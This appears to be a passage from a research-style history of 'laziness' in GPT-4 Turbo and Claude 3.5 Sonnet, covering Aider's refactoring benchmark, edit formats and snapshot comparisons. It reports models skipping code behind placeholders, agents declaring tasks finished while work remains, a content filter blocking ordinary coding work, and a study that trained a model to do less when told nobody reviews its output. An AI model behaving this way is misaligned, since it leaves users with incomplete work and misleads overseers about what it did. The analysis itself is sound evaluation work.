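| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The second and third versions differed by only about 3,400 examples, yet the maximum output length doubled, so the total amount of training data can't explain the difference. When the researchers added 6,000 examples of between 2,000 and 32,000 words, their models could write more than 10,000 words. They also noted that developers often use existing models to write training examples, which passes the old model's length limit on to the new one.

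OpenAI has not published GPT-4 Turbo's fine-tuning examples. If they were short, that could explain the model's trouble with long files, but not its trouble with Matthew Wensing's list of weeks, which needed only about 150 words. Trouble with short requests would need a different explanation, such as fine-tuning examples that had placeholders in place of code. *LongWriter* did not test that explanation.

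Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, come closer, because they deliberately trained a version of Qwen3-8B to leave work unfinished. The user gives the model a list of items and a task to apply to each one. If the system prompt indicates that nobody will review the reply, the model completes the task for only some of the items. Otherwise it completes it for all of them. In ten attempts to elicit this behaviour by other means, it appeared no more often than in a control model.

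So training can instil laziness, and a few words in the system prompt can switch it on. The same weights could therefore be lazy in ChatGPT and thorough through the API. But the researchers instilled the habit on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces it by accident. Laziness also may not be especially easy to teach. When the researchers trained only 5% of the parameters on 450 blatant examples, all five of their trained models struggled to learn it, including the one that was already lazy. The four other habits in the study, such as flattery, were easier to bring out. The researchers suspect that the list format caused the difference.

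### Preference training

Preference training can make replies longer or shorter, depending on what the reward model scores highly. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training against a reward that favoured length raised Qwen3-8B's average reply on a test of chat quality from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a method that corrected for length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The model therefore did not need the extra length to improve, and most of it was probably padding.

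Developers who try to prevent padding can overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length, then with a wordier version of the correct one. The wordier versions averaged 477 words, up from 171. An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was wordy, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

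If OpenAI's reward model had a similar bias in 2023, training GPT-4 Turbo with it could have taught the model to leave things out. But one API user had complained that gpt-4-1106-preview was wordier than GPT-4, which doesn't fit a general preference for brevity. A reward model that couldn't distinguish finished code from a tidy outline would fit both complaints, since it might score a long explanation around a placeholder as highly as the code itself.

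Ma and Liu suggested that a preference for brevity caused the omissions they found in 2025. They counted a reply as lazy if it was much shorter than requested and missed at least one explicit requirement. Every default reply met that definition. GPT-4o missed two of five topics in a question about quantum mechanics, and a DeepSeek model wrote 130 words when they asked for 1,000.

However, they used only three prompts and reported no repeated runs. They scored coverage partly by looking for keywords, so a reply could score well by naming a topic without explaining it. They had no access to the models' training and did not compare versions before and after preference training. They found that later models still left out requested parts, but they did not establish why, and they did not test GPT-4 Turbo.

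Much more data exists on recent agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that handle cases on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. The agent had done some work in 97% of those 744 runs. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit, while a model called Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. Such differences suggest that training affects when a model stops, but they don't show which stage of training is responsible.

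### Cost, the system prompt and expectations

Some users suspected OpenAI of making GPT-4 write less to save money. OpenAI had a motive, since every token takes computing power to produce and the company was short of capacity in mid-November. Shorter replies would save money on ChatGPT subscribers, who paid a fixed fee, but would also reduce income from API customers, who paid by the token. If OpenAI was shortening replies to save money, the change should therefore have affected ChatGPT more than the API, but nobody published a comparison.

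Incomplete answers don't necessarily save money, because users ask again. Wensing's 50 lines of code needed about 400 tokens, which would cost 1.2 cents at API prices. If the model first writes a 100-token template (0.3 cents), then reads 200 tokens of conversation (0.2 cents) and writes the full answer (1.2 cents), the total is 1.7 cents. OpenAI saves money only if enough users give up, finish the work themselves or run into ChatGPT's message limit.

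It is more plausible that cost had an indirect effect. OpenAI charged half as much for GPT-4 Turbo's output as for GPT-4's, which suggests that the new model was cheaper to run. If OpenAI accepted or didn't notice some loss of thoroughness when making the model cheaper, then cost contributed without any plan to make GPT-4 lazy.

OpenAI may also have changed ChatGPT's system prompt, perhaps to ask for shorter replies. Its statement about the model did not rule this out. If the system prompt were the whole cause, developers who wrote their own would not have seen the problem. The replies Lynch got through the API averaged about 1,000 tokens, more than the 850 or so at which one forum user thought GPT-4's replies now stopped. If there was such a cap, it was probably specific to ChatGPT. Lynch did not report how many replies contained placeholders.

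The software around a model, called its harness, can greatly affect how much of a task it completes. *SkillHorizon* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same 50 finance tasks in two harnesses. The model completed 18% of them in the researchers' standard setup and 84% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The switch changed the tools, the route to the model and the handling of long histories together, so the researchers couldn't tell which change mattered. In another task in the standard setup, the model stopped after 11 of 81 pages with about 90% of its permitted tool calls unused, and a user who saw only that result might well have blamed the model.

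Finally, users' expectations may have changed. Willison guessed in the summer that users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. They may also have begun to ask for more. Longer tasks give a model more chances to leave something out, so a user who moved from small scripts to larger programs would see more laziness even if the model hadn't changed. Ma and Liu cite work by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o, given ten instructions, followed all of them only about 15% of the time.

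Higher expectations can't explain the result of Ethan Mollick's repeated requests, though.

### Verdicts

Training is the most likely main cause. The complaints increased soon after a new model came out, some came from API users, and OpenAI said that training runs can produce unexpected differences. This evidence is circumstantial, and only OpenAI has the data to identify which stage of training was responsible.

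| Proposed cause | Verdict | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Winter break | Very unlikely to explain the complaints, even if Lynch's small gap was real | A count of omissions for all twelve months on several tasks |
| Short training examples | Plausible for long replies, but not for short ones | The lengths of OpenAI's examples, and how many contain placeholders |
| Preference training | Plausible for short and long replies, but untested on GPT-4 Turbo | The reward model's scores for complete and abbreviated versions of the same answer |
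| Deliberate cost saving | No direct evidence, and OpenAI denied any intent | Internal records of OpenAI's decisions |
| A cheaper model that was less thorough | Plausible | OpenAI's comparisons of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo before release |
| ChatGPT's system prompt or harness | May have contributed in ChatGPT, but can't explain laziness through the API | The same snapshot with and without ChatGPT's system prompt and tools |
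| Changed expectations | Probably added to the complaints, but can't explain all of them | Old prompts, run repeatedly on old and new snapshots |

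## December 2023: a benchmark for skipped code and a workaround

The tests of dates and tips mostly measured reply length. In December 2023 Paul Gauthier, who wrote the coding tool Aider, counted skipped code instead. Aider sends a programmer's request and files to a language model, then applies the model's edits to the files. Gauthier found that GPT-4 Turbo skipped less code when Aider asked for the edits in a different format.

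### Finding tasks that provoked laziness

Gauthier already tested models on 133 Python exercises from the teaching site Exercism. In Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, he wrote that GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three of them. Those exercises had the most code and involved refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. So he built a new benchmark from refactoring tasks in large files.

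In each task, the model must move a method out of a class, which is a block of code that groups related functions, called methods. In one task, it must turn the method `_set_csrf_cookie` of the class `CsrfViewMiddleware` into a standalone function with the same name and update every call to it. This takes no new logic and mostly involves copying code the model has been given, so difficulty is an unlikely reason for leaving the code out.

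To find suitable methods, Gauthier scanned nine popular open-source Python projects with a short script. The script used Python's built-in parser, which turns a program into a syntax tree, where each node is one element of the program's structure. The line `total = price * quantity` has nine nodes: one for the assignment, one for the product, one for the multiplication sign, and two for each of the three names (one for the name itself and one for whether the line reads or sets it).

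The script looked for methods with at least 100 to 250 nodes, in classes with at least twice as much code as the method. The method also could not use `self`, Python's usual name for the object a method belongs to, because a method that doesn't use it works just as well outside its class. The script found 89 suitable files, and each became a task.

A result passes if it meets four conditions:

1. The edited file is valid Python.
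2. The method now exists as a function outside the class.
3. The new function has about as many nodes as the original method.
4. The class is still in the file, and has shrunk by about the number of nodes in the method.

The third check catches most placeholders, because Python's parser discards comments. Suppose the model has to move this code:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, distance):
    cost = 5 + weight * 2
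    if distance > 100:
        cost = cost + 10
    return cost
```

It has 32 nodes. A lazy reply might contain this instead:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, distance):
    # ...include original method body...
    pass
```

This version has five nodes: the function, its parameter list, the two parameters and `pass`. It is valid Python and has the right name, so it passes the first two checks, but it falls 27 nodes short on the third. The fourth check catches placeholders elsewhere in the class, because replacing the other methods with "rest of class unchanged" shrinks the class far too much.

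The counts only need to match approximately, since even a correct answer changes them a little. For instance, dropping the `self` parameter removes one node, and changing a call from `self._set_csrf_cookie` to `_set_csrf_cookie` removes two.

The 4,096-token output limit probably doesn't explain failures on these tasks. Simple Python code takes roughly one token per node, so a model could write out a 250-node method twice, once to delete it and once to add it, in about 500 tokens.

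### Two ways to write the same edit

For GPT-4, Aider had been using search-and-replace blocks, in which the model copies the lines it is changing and then writes the lines that should replace them. Gauthier compared these with unified diffs, the format in which the version-control program Git normally displays changes. A unified diff that raises the surcharge in the shipping example looks like this:

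```diff
--- a/shipping.py
+++ b/shipping.py
@@ ... @@
     if distance > 100:
-        cost = cost + 10
+        cost = cost + 15
     return cost
```

A minus sign marks a line to delete and a plus sign marks a line to add. Unmarked lines stay the same and show where the edit belongs. A standard unified diff also has line numbers between the @ signs, but GPT models had done badly with line numbers in Gauthier's tests, so Aider told the model to leave them out. Aider then searched the file for the unmarked and minus lines together and replaced them with the unmarked and plus lines. Both formats therefore give Aider the old lines and the new ones, in different notation.

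Gauthier ran the benchmark on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo and on the older GPT-4 from June.

| | Search-and-replace blocks | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview, tasks passed | 20% | 61% |
| gpt-4-1106-preview, tasks with placeholders | 12 of 89 | 4 of 89 |
| gpt-4-0613, tasks passed | 26% | 59% |

The "3X less lazy" in Gauthier's title refers to the fall from 12 tasks with placeholders to 4. The number of tasks passed rose by 36, from about 18 to about 54, while the number with placeholders fell by only eight, so most of the gain had another cause. With search-and-replace blocks, GPT-4 Turbo failed about 71 tasks, and placeholders can account for at most 12 of those. In the other 59 or so, Aider may have been unable to apply the edit, or the model may have dropped code without leaving a comment.

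Gauthier had described this problem with Aider's older exercises in *GPT code editing benchmarks*. To pass, a model has to write correct code and format it so that Aider can save it, and changing the edit format often affects both. Aider's later benchmark reports count lazy comments and malformed replies separately. In a sample report from July 2024 in Aider's documentation, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote no lazy comments in 225 test cases but gave four malformed replies.

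Along with the new format, Aider's system prompt encouraged the model to rewrite whole functions instead of scattered lines. Without this advice, the model made 30 to 50% more editing errors. Aider also tried to apply diffs that contained mistakes, such as wrong indentation or a missing plus sign. When Gauthier turned this off, editing errors on the Exercism exercises increased ninefold. Applying a faulty diff can raise the pass rate, but it can't restore code that the model never wrote, so it doesn't explain the drop in placeholders.

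### Why the format might matter

Gauthier thought unified diffs made GPT act as if it were writing data for a program rather than talking to a person. Programmers usually apply diffs with a program called patch, which is fairly rigid, and he wrote that this "seems to encourage rigor". A comment like "include original method body" makes sense to a person, but patch would insert it into the file.

This is plausible but incomplete, because programs also read search-and-replace blocks and JSON, a strict format for structured data. Gauthier found that GPT-4 Turbo edited code less well when it had to return the code in JSON. He tested this again on four newer models in August 2024, and Willison (2024) reproduces the results, which are averages of five runs. Each model passed fewer tasks when it returned its code as JSON rather than in Markdown, the simple markup chatbots use for formatting, with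 drops of 0.4 to 9.5 percentage points. These scores don't measure laziness directly, but they show that a strict, machine-readable format doesn't by itself make a model more careful.

Familiarity probably matters too. Gauthier recommended a format already familiar to GPT, whose training data contained many unified diffs. Most of those diffs probably recorded real changes to working programs, where placeholders are rarer than in tutorials and forum answers. If so, asking for a diff makes the model more likely to imitate examples in which people wrote out all the code. Nobody has tested this on GPT-4 Turbo.

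Gauthier also tested an emotional appeal, a prompt saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and feared "truncated code trauma". Scores fell with both edit formats. This is better evidence of whether such appeals help a model finish its work than Theia Vogel's test of tips, but it doesn't show which of the four claims lowered the scores, or whether the prompt led to more placeholders or just more faulty edits. Gauthier also tried telling the model to be tireless and diligent, but unified diffs outperformed that and everything else he tried by a wide margin.

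### The June version of GPT-4

The June snapshot of GPT-4 improved from 26% to 59%, almost as much as GPT-4 Turbo, so GPT-4 was already sensitive to the edit format before Turbo. These scores understate how well it did on the files it could read, because 28% of the tasks were too large for its context window of about 8,000 tokens, which was far smaller than Turbo's. On the 72% that fit, it passed about 36% with search-and-replace blocks (26 ÷ 72) and 82% with unified diffs (59 ÷ 72).

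June's 82% and Turbo's 61% are not directly comparable, because Turbo's score also includes the 25 or so largest files, which are probably harder. Gauthier did not publish separate scores by file size. On the other 64 tasks, Turbo could have passed anywhere from about 29 (45%), if it passed all of the largest ones, to about 54 (84%), if it failed them all. June's 82% lies within that range, so either model could have been better on the smaller files.

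The comparison is a little clearer with search-and-replace blocks. Turbo passed about 18 tasks overall, so it can't have passed more than 28% of the smaller ones, compared with 36% for the June version. The gap is at least five tasks, which is small enough to be luck. Gauthier gave placeholder counts only for Turbo, so we can't tell from his results whether it skipped code more often than its predecessor, as many users believed.

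### How much the benchmark can support

The placeholder counts are small. Gauthier used the same 89 tasks for both formats, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many tasks had placeholders in both. If all four tasks with placeholders under unified diffs were also among the 12 with placeholders under the other format, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. If none were, it would occur about 7.7% of the time. The rise in the pass rate is much too large to be due to chance.

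Gauthier was also testing his own tool, and he used the benchmark to help design the winning format. When someone tests many formats on the same tasks, the best score usually reflects a little luck, so 61% is probably a little high. But the tasks and method are public, so others can repeat the test.

According to Aider's description, the benchmark is "not a rigorous test" of the refactoring. A function could have the right number of nodes and still use the wrong variable. The benchmark was also meant to provoke laziness, so its placeholder rate of 13% (12 of 89 tasks) can't be taken as the rate for ordinary requests. GPT-4 Turbo was lazy about 2% of the time on the Exercism exercises, but those were shorter than much of the code people write at work.

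Even so, the same snapshot produced fewer placeholders on the same tasks when Aider asked for edits in a different format. Part of the laziness therefore depended on the requested format, and a toolmaker could reduce it without a new model. Aider 0.19.0 made unified diffs the default for gpt-4-1106-preview. The change did not help people using ChatGPT in a browser.

Gauthier built a test of skipped code because of the complaints, kept the format that scored best out of several, and passed it on to everyone who installed the new version. This was selection in the full sense, but it acted on the harness, not the model. The gain did not carry over reliably to new models. According to Aider's release notes, the April 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo scored only 34.1% on the benchmark.

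### Later research on edit formats

Later studies mostly measured failed edits instead of placeholders, so they are relevant to the larger part of Gauthier's result. They all found that the format can matter a great deal, but they differ on which format is best.

*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tested the edit format separately by giving models the old and new versions of a file and asking only for the edit that turns one into the other. Because the model already has the new code, it cannot fail from being unsure what that code should be. The table shows how often the edit produced the new file exactly, ignoring blank lines.

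| Model | Search-and-replace | Standard unified diff | Unified diff without line numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 41% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 81% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7% | 50% | 44% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 82% | 83% |

For the larger models, this is the reverse of what Gauthier found with GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model, still did better with unified diffs. Glukhov and colleagues point out that Gauthier made his comparisons to design a tool and did not study formats systematically. But their own test did not involve long refactoring or GPT-4 Turbo, so both results may be right. Gauthier had already found that the best format varied by model in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus worked best with search-and-replace blocks in Aider's tests.

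There is better evidence for two of Gauthier's design choices, dropping line numbers and asking for whole blocks of code. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write edits in different formats. Averaged over several editing benchmarks, the copy that used standard unified diffs with line numbers passed 33% of tasks. The copy that located edits by the surrounding text passed 54%, and the copy that rewrote whole functions passed 57%, level with rewriting the entire file. Cheng and colleagues still listed informal placeholders, which they too called "lazy coding", among the faults of current models.

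The least reliable models tend to gain most from a better format. Kim, Hsu and colleagues, in *CodeStruct*, let models address their edits to named functions and classes instead of matching text, and found the largest benefit for models that often failed to produce a valid edit. _can1357 (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, gave 16 models the same 180 small bugs to fix with three different edit tools. One model, Grok Code Fast 1, went from 6.7% with a patch format to 68.3% with a format that gives every line a short tag, so that the model can cite the tag instead of copying the line. (The post credits GPT-4 Turbo with Gauthier's rise from 26% to 59%, but those were the June GPT-4's scores.)

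*Hashline vs Replace*, a smaller test by nwyin, found no clear winner between tagged lines and search-and-replace. Results differed more between models than between formats. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95% of the Python bugs with search-and-replace and 70% with tags, while GPT-4.1 mini did slightly better with tags in Rust. Each language had only 20 bugs, so a single bug changes a score by five percentage points. The test also left out the patch format, which had caused the worst failures in the larger comparison.

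The format that works best for a model can also change when its developer trains a new version. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) found that two new Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields to their edits in Pi, an open-source coding agent. Older Anthropic models did not. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 did this about 20% of the time. The replacement code was correct in the cases Ronacher inspected, but Pi rejected the edits because of the extra fields. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trains its models with its own coding tool, Claude Code, which uses a different edit format and silently ignores unexpected fields. If so, the newer models have learned that format so well that they are worse at using others.

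## January to October 2024: OpenAI's updates and whether the models changed

### The January snapshot

Aider's new edit format reduced laziness without changing GPT-4 Turbo. On 25 January 2024, OpenAI updated the model, releasing a snapshot called gpt-4-0125-preview. According to OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), it "completes tasks like code generation more thoroughly" than the November snapshot and is "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'".

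OpenAI claimed that the model wrote more complete code, but for laziness in general it stated only an aim. It gave no figures for either, though the same post included test scores for its new embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that software can compare. The smaller one scored 44.0% on a multilingual search test, up from 31.4% for its predecessor. OpenAI also didn't explain what had caused the laziness or how it had tried to reduce it, so outsiders could not tell whether it had changed the training examples, changed the reward model or simply picked a better training run.

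*GPT 4 0125 Preview Results*, by awacke1, reproduced OpenAI's table of models, which still listed an output limit of 4,096 tokens. The update might therefore help someone who wanted a list of 23 weeks, but not someone who wanted a 1,000-line file in one reply.

OpenAI also reported that over 70% of requests from GPT-4 API customers had moved to GPT-4 Turbo since November. It credited the model's newer knowledge, larger context window and lower prices. Many developers had adopted the model despite the complaints, but the figure is a share of requests, not customers, and lower prices encourage people to send more requests. If half the customers had switched and each sent 2.4 times as many requests as before, Turbo's share would be about 70%. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for ChatGPT subscribers, who had made many of the complaints.

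OpenAI introduced the model name gpt-4-turbo-preview with the January snapshot. The name would always point to the latest preview version, so developers who used it would get each new version automatically.

Ten days later, on 4 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked on X that GPT-4 had been slow to start on its New Year's resolutions but "should now be much less lazy". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be 'much less lazy' in future* (2024) took the joke to mean that the updates were still reaching users, and noted that OpenAI's method "isn't obvious". Altman did not name a snapshot or say whether he meant ChatGPT, the API or both, and his post gave no evidence that the fix had worked.

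### Conflicting reports

Developers disagreed about the January snapshot. A developer at Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, called it much better than November's, though "still sometimes pretty lazy".

The developer was answering a delighted user who had just got 400 lines of Python out of Cursor over four replies, three days after giving up on refactoring the same file. Asked what had changed, the developer said that Cursor had gone back to an older prompt, and then confirmed that it was using the January snapshot. The improvement therefore probably came from the prompt, not from OpenAI's update. Each reply still averaged only 100 lines, or about 800 tokens at 8 tokens a line, which is a fifth of the output limit.

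The January snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo did worse than November's on Aider's refactoring benchmark, in which a model must move a method out of a class without skipping code. A Cursor user's post, *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*, reported the result but gave no score. Aider's *Release history* is consistent with that result, showing that version 0.23.0 added support for the January snapshot but left the GPT-4 Turbo shortcut pointing to November's.

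These reports don't necessarily conflict. Cursor's developer described everyday use with Cursor's prompts, while Gauthier tested large refactoring jobs with Aider's. Neither report separates the model's effects from those of the software around it.

### How a fix can work while a score falls

A fix that helps with ordinary requests can make a model worse at unusual ones. Suppose 98% of coding requests are short and 2% are large refactoring jobs. Suppose also that the old snapshot skips code in 5% of the short requests and 13% of the large ones, while the new snapshot skips code in 2% and 25%. The rate across all requests would fall from about 5.2% to 2.5%, but a benchmark made up only of large refactoring jobs would correctly show laziness almost doubling.

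The pass rate on Aider's benchmark also depends on much more than placeholders, as the December results showed. With unified diffs, only four of the November snapshot's results contained placeholders, so removing them all could have raised the number of passes from about 54 to 58 at most, or from 61% to 65%. If the new snapshot left no placeholders but made 15 more faulty edits, it would pass 43 tasks, or 48%, and anyone using the pass rate to measure laziness would wrongly conclude that the model had become lazier.

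Aider was also better suited to the November snapshot, because Gauthier had used it to develop the edit format and accompanying instructions. Changing the format alone had moved that snapshot's score by 41 points. A new snapshot that suited a different format could score worse in Aider while writing more complete code elsewhere.

Gauthier had some reason to read the score as a sign of laziness, because Aider reported in December that it correlated well with other signs, such as new comments containing an ellipsis. But that correlation might not hold for a model trained to avoid such comments, since a model can drop code without leaving a comment. A clearer test would run both snapshots several times with each edit format and count placeholders, silent omissions and faulty edits separately.

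### The April snapshot

The evidence is better for OpenAI's next version, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, which could also read images. Best of AI's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding*, a summary of Aider's test results, gives it 34% on the refactoring benchmark and calls it the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models. The model often wrote comments in place of necessary code. It scored 62% on Aider's ordinary code-editing exercises, below every earlier GPT-4 model. Aider kept the November snapshot as its default.

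The 34% score means about 24 fewer tasks passed than when the November snapshot scored 61% in December, a gap too large to be luck. Aider had changed between the two tests, but its release notes describe the changes to unified diffs as improvements, so they are unlikely to account for most of the drop. Because the model also wrote comments in place of code, the result is stronger evidence of laziness than a low pass rate alone.

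Yet users preferred the April snapshot on Chatbot Arena, a website where they give two models the same prompt and vote for the better reply. Hi-Network's *GPT-4 Turbo reclaims the best AI model crown from Anthropic’s Claude 3* reported that on 13 April the new snapshot led the site's rankings both overall and for coding. The November snapshot, which users had called lazy, was third overall among 82 models.

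Voters on such a site can judge a reply without running the code, and many ask short questions that leave the model little to skip. A model can therefore win most votes and still work poorly for someone with a 2,000-line file. A company that chose its releases by votes like these would be selecting for replies that people like at first sight, which may be incomplete.

The April snapshot also did better on tests of mathematics and reasoning. OpenAI's own chart, reproduced in HotHardware's *OpenAI ChatGPT GPT-4 Turbo Gets A Mid-Life Boost*, showed gains on two mathematics tests and on DROP, a test of reasoning about written passages. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)* lists a score of 47% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, against 40% for an earlier GPT-4 Turbo. These tests reward a correct final answer and don't require the model to copy out hundreds of lines of existing code,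 so an update could raise its scores and still make it lazier.

| GPT-4 Turbo snapshot | Evidence that it was lazy | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Many user complaints; placeholders in 4 or 12 of Aider's 89 refactoring tasks, depending on the edit format | 61% on Aider's refactoring benchmark with unified diffs; third overall in Chatbot Arena in April 2024 |
| January 2024 | Second-hand report that Aider's benchmark showed it to be lazier than November's | OpenAI's claim of more thorough code; a Cursor developer's view that it was much better |
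| April 2024 | 34% on Aider's refactoring benchmark, with comments in place of code | First overall and for coding in Chatbot Arena; higher mathematics scores |

The models had changed, but there is no sign of steady progress towards complete answers. January's update may well have helped with everyday requests, but no published measurement confirms it. By April, GPT-4 Turbo was worse than it had been in November at the only kind of task where anyone had counted skipped code. If OpenAI was testing for completeness before releases by then, either the tests did not cover tasks like Gauthier's or OpenAI decided that other gains mattered more.

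### New competitors

Until early 2024, people who disliked GPT-4 Turbo had no equally capable model to switch to. In *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, published on 8 March 2024, Simon Willison counted four new models from four companies that had come out within four weeks and performed near or above GPT-4's level.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus completed 68.4% of Aider's code-editing exercises, a record at the time, according to Aider. Gauthier pointed out that this was only a few points above GPT-4 Turbo, and that Opus was slower and more expensive. Anthropic's content filter also blocked some work, including a program that prints the lyrics of a drinking song about beer and, for no clear reason, work on some large open-source projects.

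Best of AI's *GPT-4o takes #1 & #2 on the Aider LLM leaderboards* (2024) reported that Opus led Aider's refactoring table in May with 72.3%, ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-4o with 62.9%. GPT-4o's score corresponds to 56 of the 89 tasks. Opus's score falls between 64 passes (71.9%) and 65 (73.0%), but it matches 60 out of 83, so Aider may have left out six tasks, perhaps because of the content filter. If those six counted as failures, Opus would score 67% and lead GPT-4o by only four tasks.

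Still, both models did far better than the April snapshot. Developers who wanted a model that would move a long method without dropping parts of it now had good alternatives from two companies.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the opposite complaint

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, and Aider's users soon complained that it wrote too much. Two days after the release, *Sonnet 3.5 is using a lot of output tokens* (vessenes, 2024) reported that a large edit had stopped at the 4,096-token output limit. Aider estimated only 3,220 tokens because Anthropic had not published its tokenizer.

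Gauthier was surprised that people were hitting the limit, because Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's models had the same one and he wrote that nobody had reported this problem with them. One user explained how a small fix could need a very long reply. A function took two arguments but should have taken four, so the model had to change the function and then every place in the program that called it.

However, much of Sonnet's output was unnecessary. In Aider, it made edits by writing search-and-replace blocks, which contain both the old lines and the new ones. When Gauthier asked it to change two lines far apart in a file, Sonnet also copied out everything between them. Another user wanted to add two settings to a list of about 90, and Sonnet wrote out the entire list twice.

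That user then told Sonnet, mostly in capitals, to keep its blocks short. It did, and the user considered the attempt a success. But the second reply added only one of the two settings from the first, and it ended by telling the user that they might need to add "hyperlink generation", which was the purpose of the missing setting. It also deleted three lines of explanatory comments from the user's code. This is a single conversation, and another attempt might have gone differently, but it shows that a request for brevity can lead a model to leave out part of the task. A company that trains its models to be concise runs the same risk.

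Gauthier first changed Aider's instructions to discourage the copying, but people kept hitting the limit. One of them suggested letting the model continue. When a reply reaches the limit, Aider sends a new request that ends with the unfinished reply, and the model carries on from the last word. Aider then joins the pieces into one answer. A reply of 10,000 tokens needs three requests. Gauthier added the feature within days, and a user who tried it on comments for a whole set of web functions called it a "game changer".

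On 15 July, Anthropic raised the limit itself. Its announcement, quoted in Willison (2024), said developers could get up to 8,192 tokens per reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by adding a line to their API requests. That is about 1,000 lines of code at 8 tokens a line. Both changes let the model finish longer work but did not make it more likely to do so.

One participant in the Aider discussion, who also used Sonnet elsewhere, welcomed the long replies, calling it "a breath of fresh air" to get an entire piece of code instead of just the changes. Another suspected that copying the surrounding code helped Sonnet write more accurately, so telling it to be brief might make its work worse, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

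### "Lazy" again by October

In August, however, users told Anthropic that Claude had become less helpful. The company replied on 26 August that its initial investigation had found no widespread issues and that it had changed neither the 3.5 Sonnet model nor the "inference pipeline", the software that runs the model (quoted in Willison, 2024).

This denial was fuller than OpenAI's in December 2023, which covered only the model, but it did not mention the system prompt of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Smith (2024), in *Sonnet 3.5 Refresh Benchmark*, found that the published version of that prompt grew from 5,797 characters on 12 July to 10,888 on 9 September. Anthropic may have lengthened it after the complaints, so the timing does not show that the prompt caused them.

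On 22 October, Anthropic replaced the model with a new version, also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some users soon described it much as people had described GPT-4 Turbo. *Is New Claude Sonnet 3.5 the Best Model for Coding?* (Liang, 2024) quotes one user who said that it always stopped in the middle of a long text and asked whether to write the full story.

The software developer Schmalbach, in *The New Claude 3.5 Sonnet is Lazy When Given Large Context*, described a similar decline over the course of a conversation. The model began by splitting its work into smaller pieces, then inserted placeholders such as "[Continue with...]", and later kept asking for permission to go on. In the end it replied only with a question about whether to proceed with the article. Schmalbach called the pattern consistent but gave no counts and no comparison with the June version. The claim would be easy to test by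 sending both versions the same request after conversations of different lengths.

Smith compared the two versions directly through the API, with the same short system prompt. The task was to rate how well a news article suited two imaginary readers. Over 200 runs, the June version wrote 47,051 tokens and the October version 33,639, or about 235 and 168 tokens per run. The October version wrote 29% less, but that does not make it lazier, because the task only required two scores. Claude 3 Opus gave only the scores, using 18 tokens per run.

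When Smith asked both versions to write the video game Asteroids, the October version produced the fuller program, though it had been briefer on another task. Its games regularly included features that the June version left out, such as collision detection and a way to restart after losing.

The October version also completed longer tasks as an agent. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* lists its "time horizon" as about 20.5 minutes, compared with 11.5 for the June version. This measure, from the evaluation group METR, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time.

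The format of the work may reconcile this result with the complaints. In a chat, a reply that stops partway with a question about whether to continue leaves the user with an unfinished article. An agent works in many short steps, such as running a command or editing one file, so a habit of writing short pieces does much less harm. The harness Anthropic built for the October version kept running the model until the model judged the task finished or ran out of context. That judgment still had to be correct, but the model did not need to fit the whole job into one reply.

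### Did developers switch models over laziness?

A few people said the models' laziness had influenced what they bought. The Cursor user who reported Aider's January result had planned to buy licences for a whole team, but dropped the plan because Cursor was, in the user's words, forcing people onto the Turbo models. The user intended to call the older GPT-4 through OpenAI's API instead, so OpenAI may not have lost any business.

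Other Cursor users, by contrast, asked Cursor in *Gpt-4-0125-preview just dropped from OpenAI* to adopt the January snapshot after testing it, and one asked for a choice between models. Because of the laziness, Cursor was considering removing GPT-4 Turbo from its command for editing code in place but keeping it for chat.

After Gauthier added the continuation feature to Aider in the summer, one user said they planned to cancel their subscriptions to both Cursor and GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. This user clearly cared about getting whole files back, but the reason for the plan was a feature of the harness, and other tools could use the same model.

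Toolmakers' decisions probably mattered more, because a default setting applies to every user who doesn't change it. Aider kept the November snapshot as its default over two newer ones that did worse on its benchmarks, and in April skipped code was part of the reason. Aider was choosing among versions OpenAI had already released, so its choices could affect later models only if OpenAI noticed and responded.

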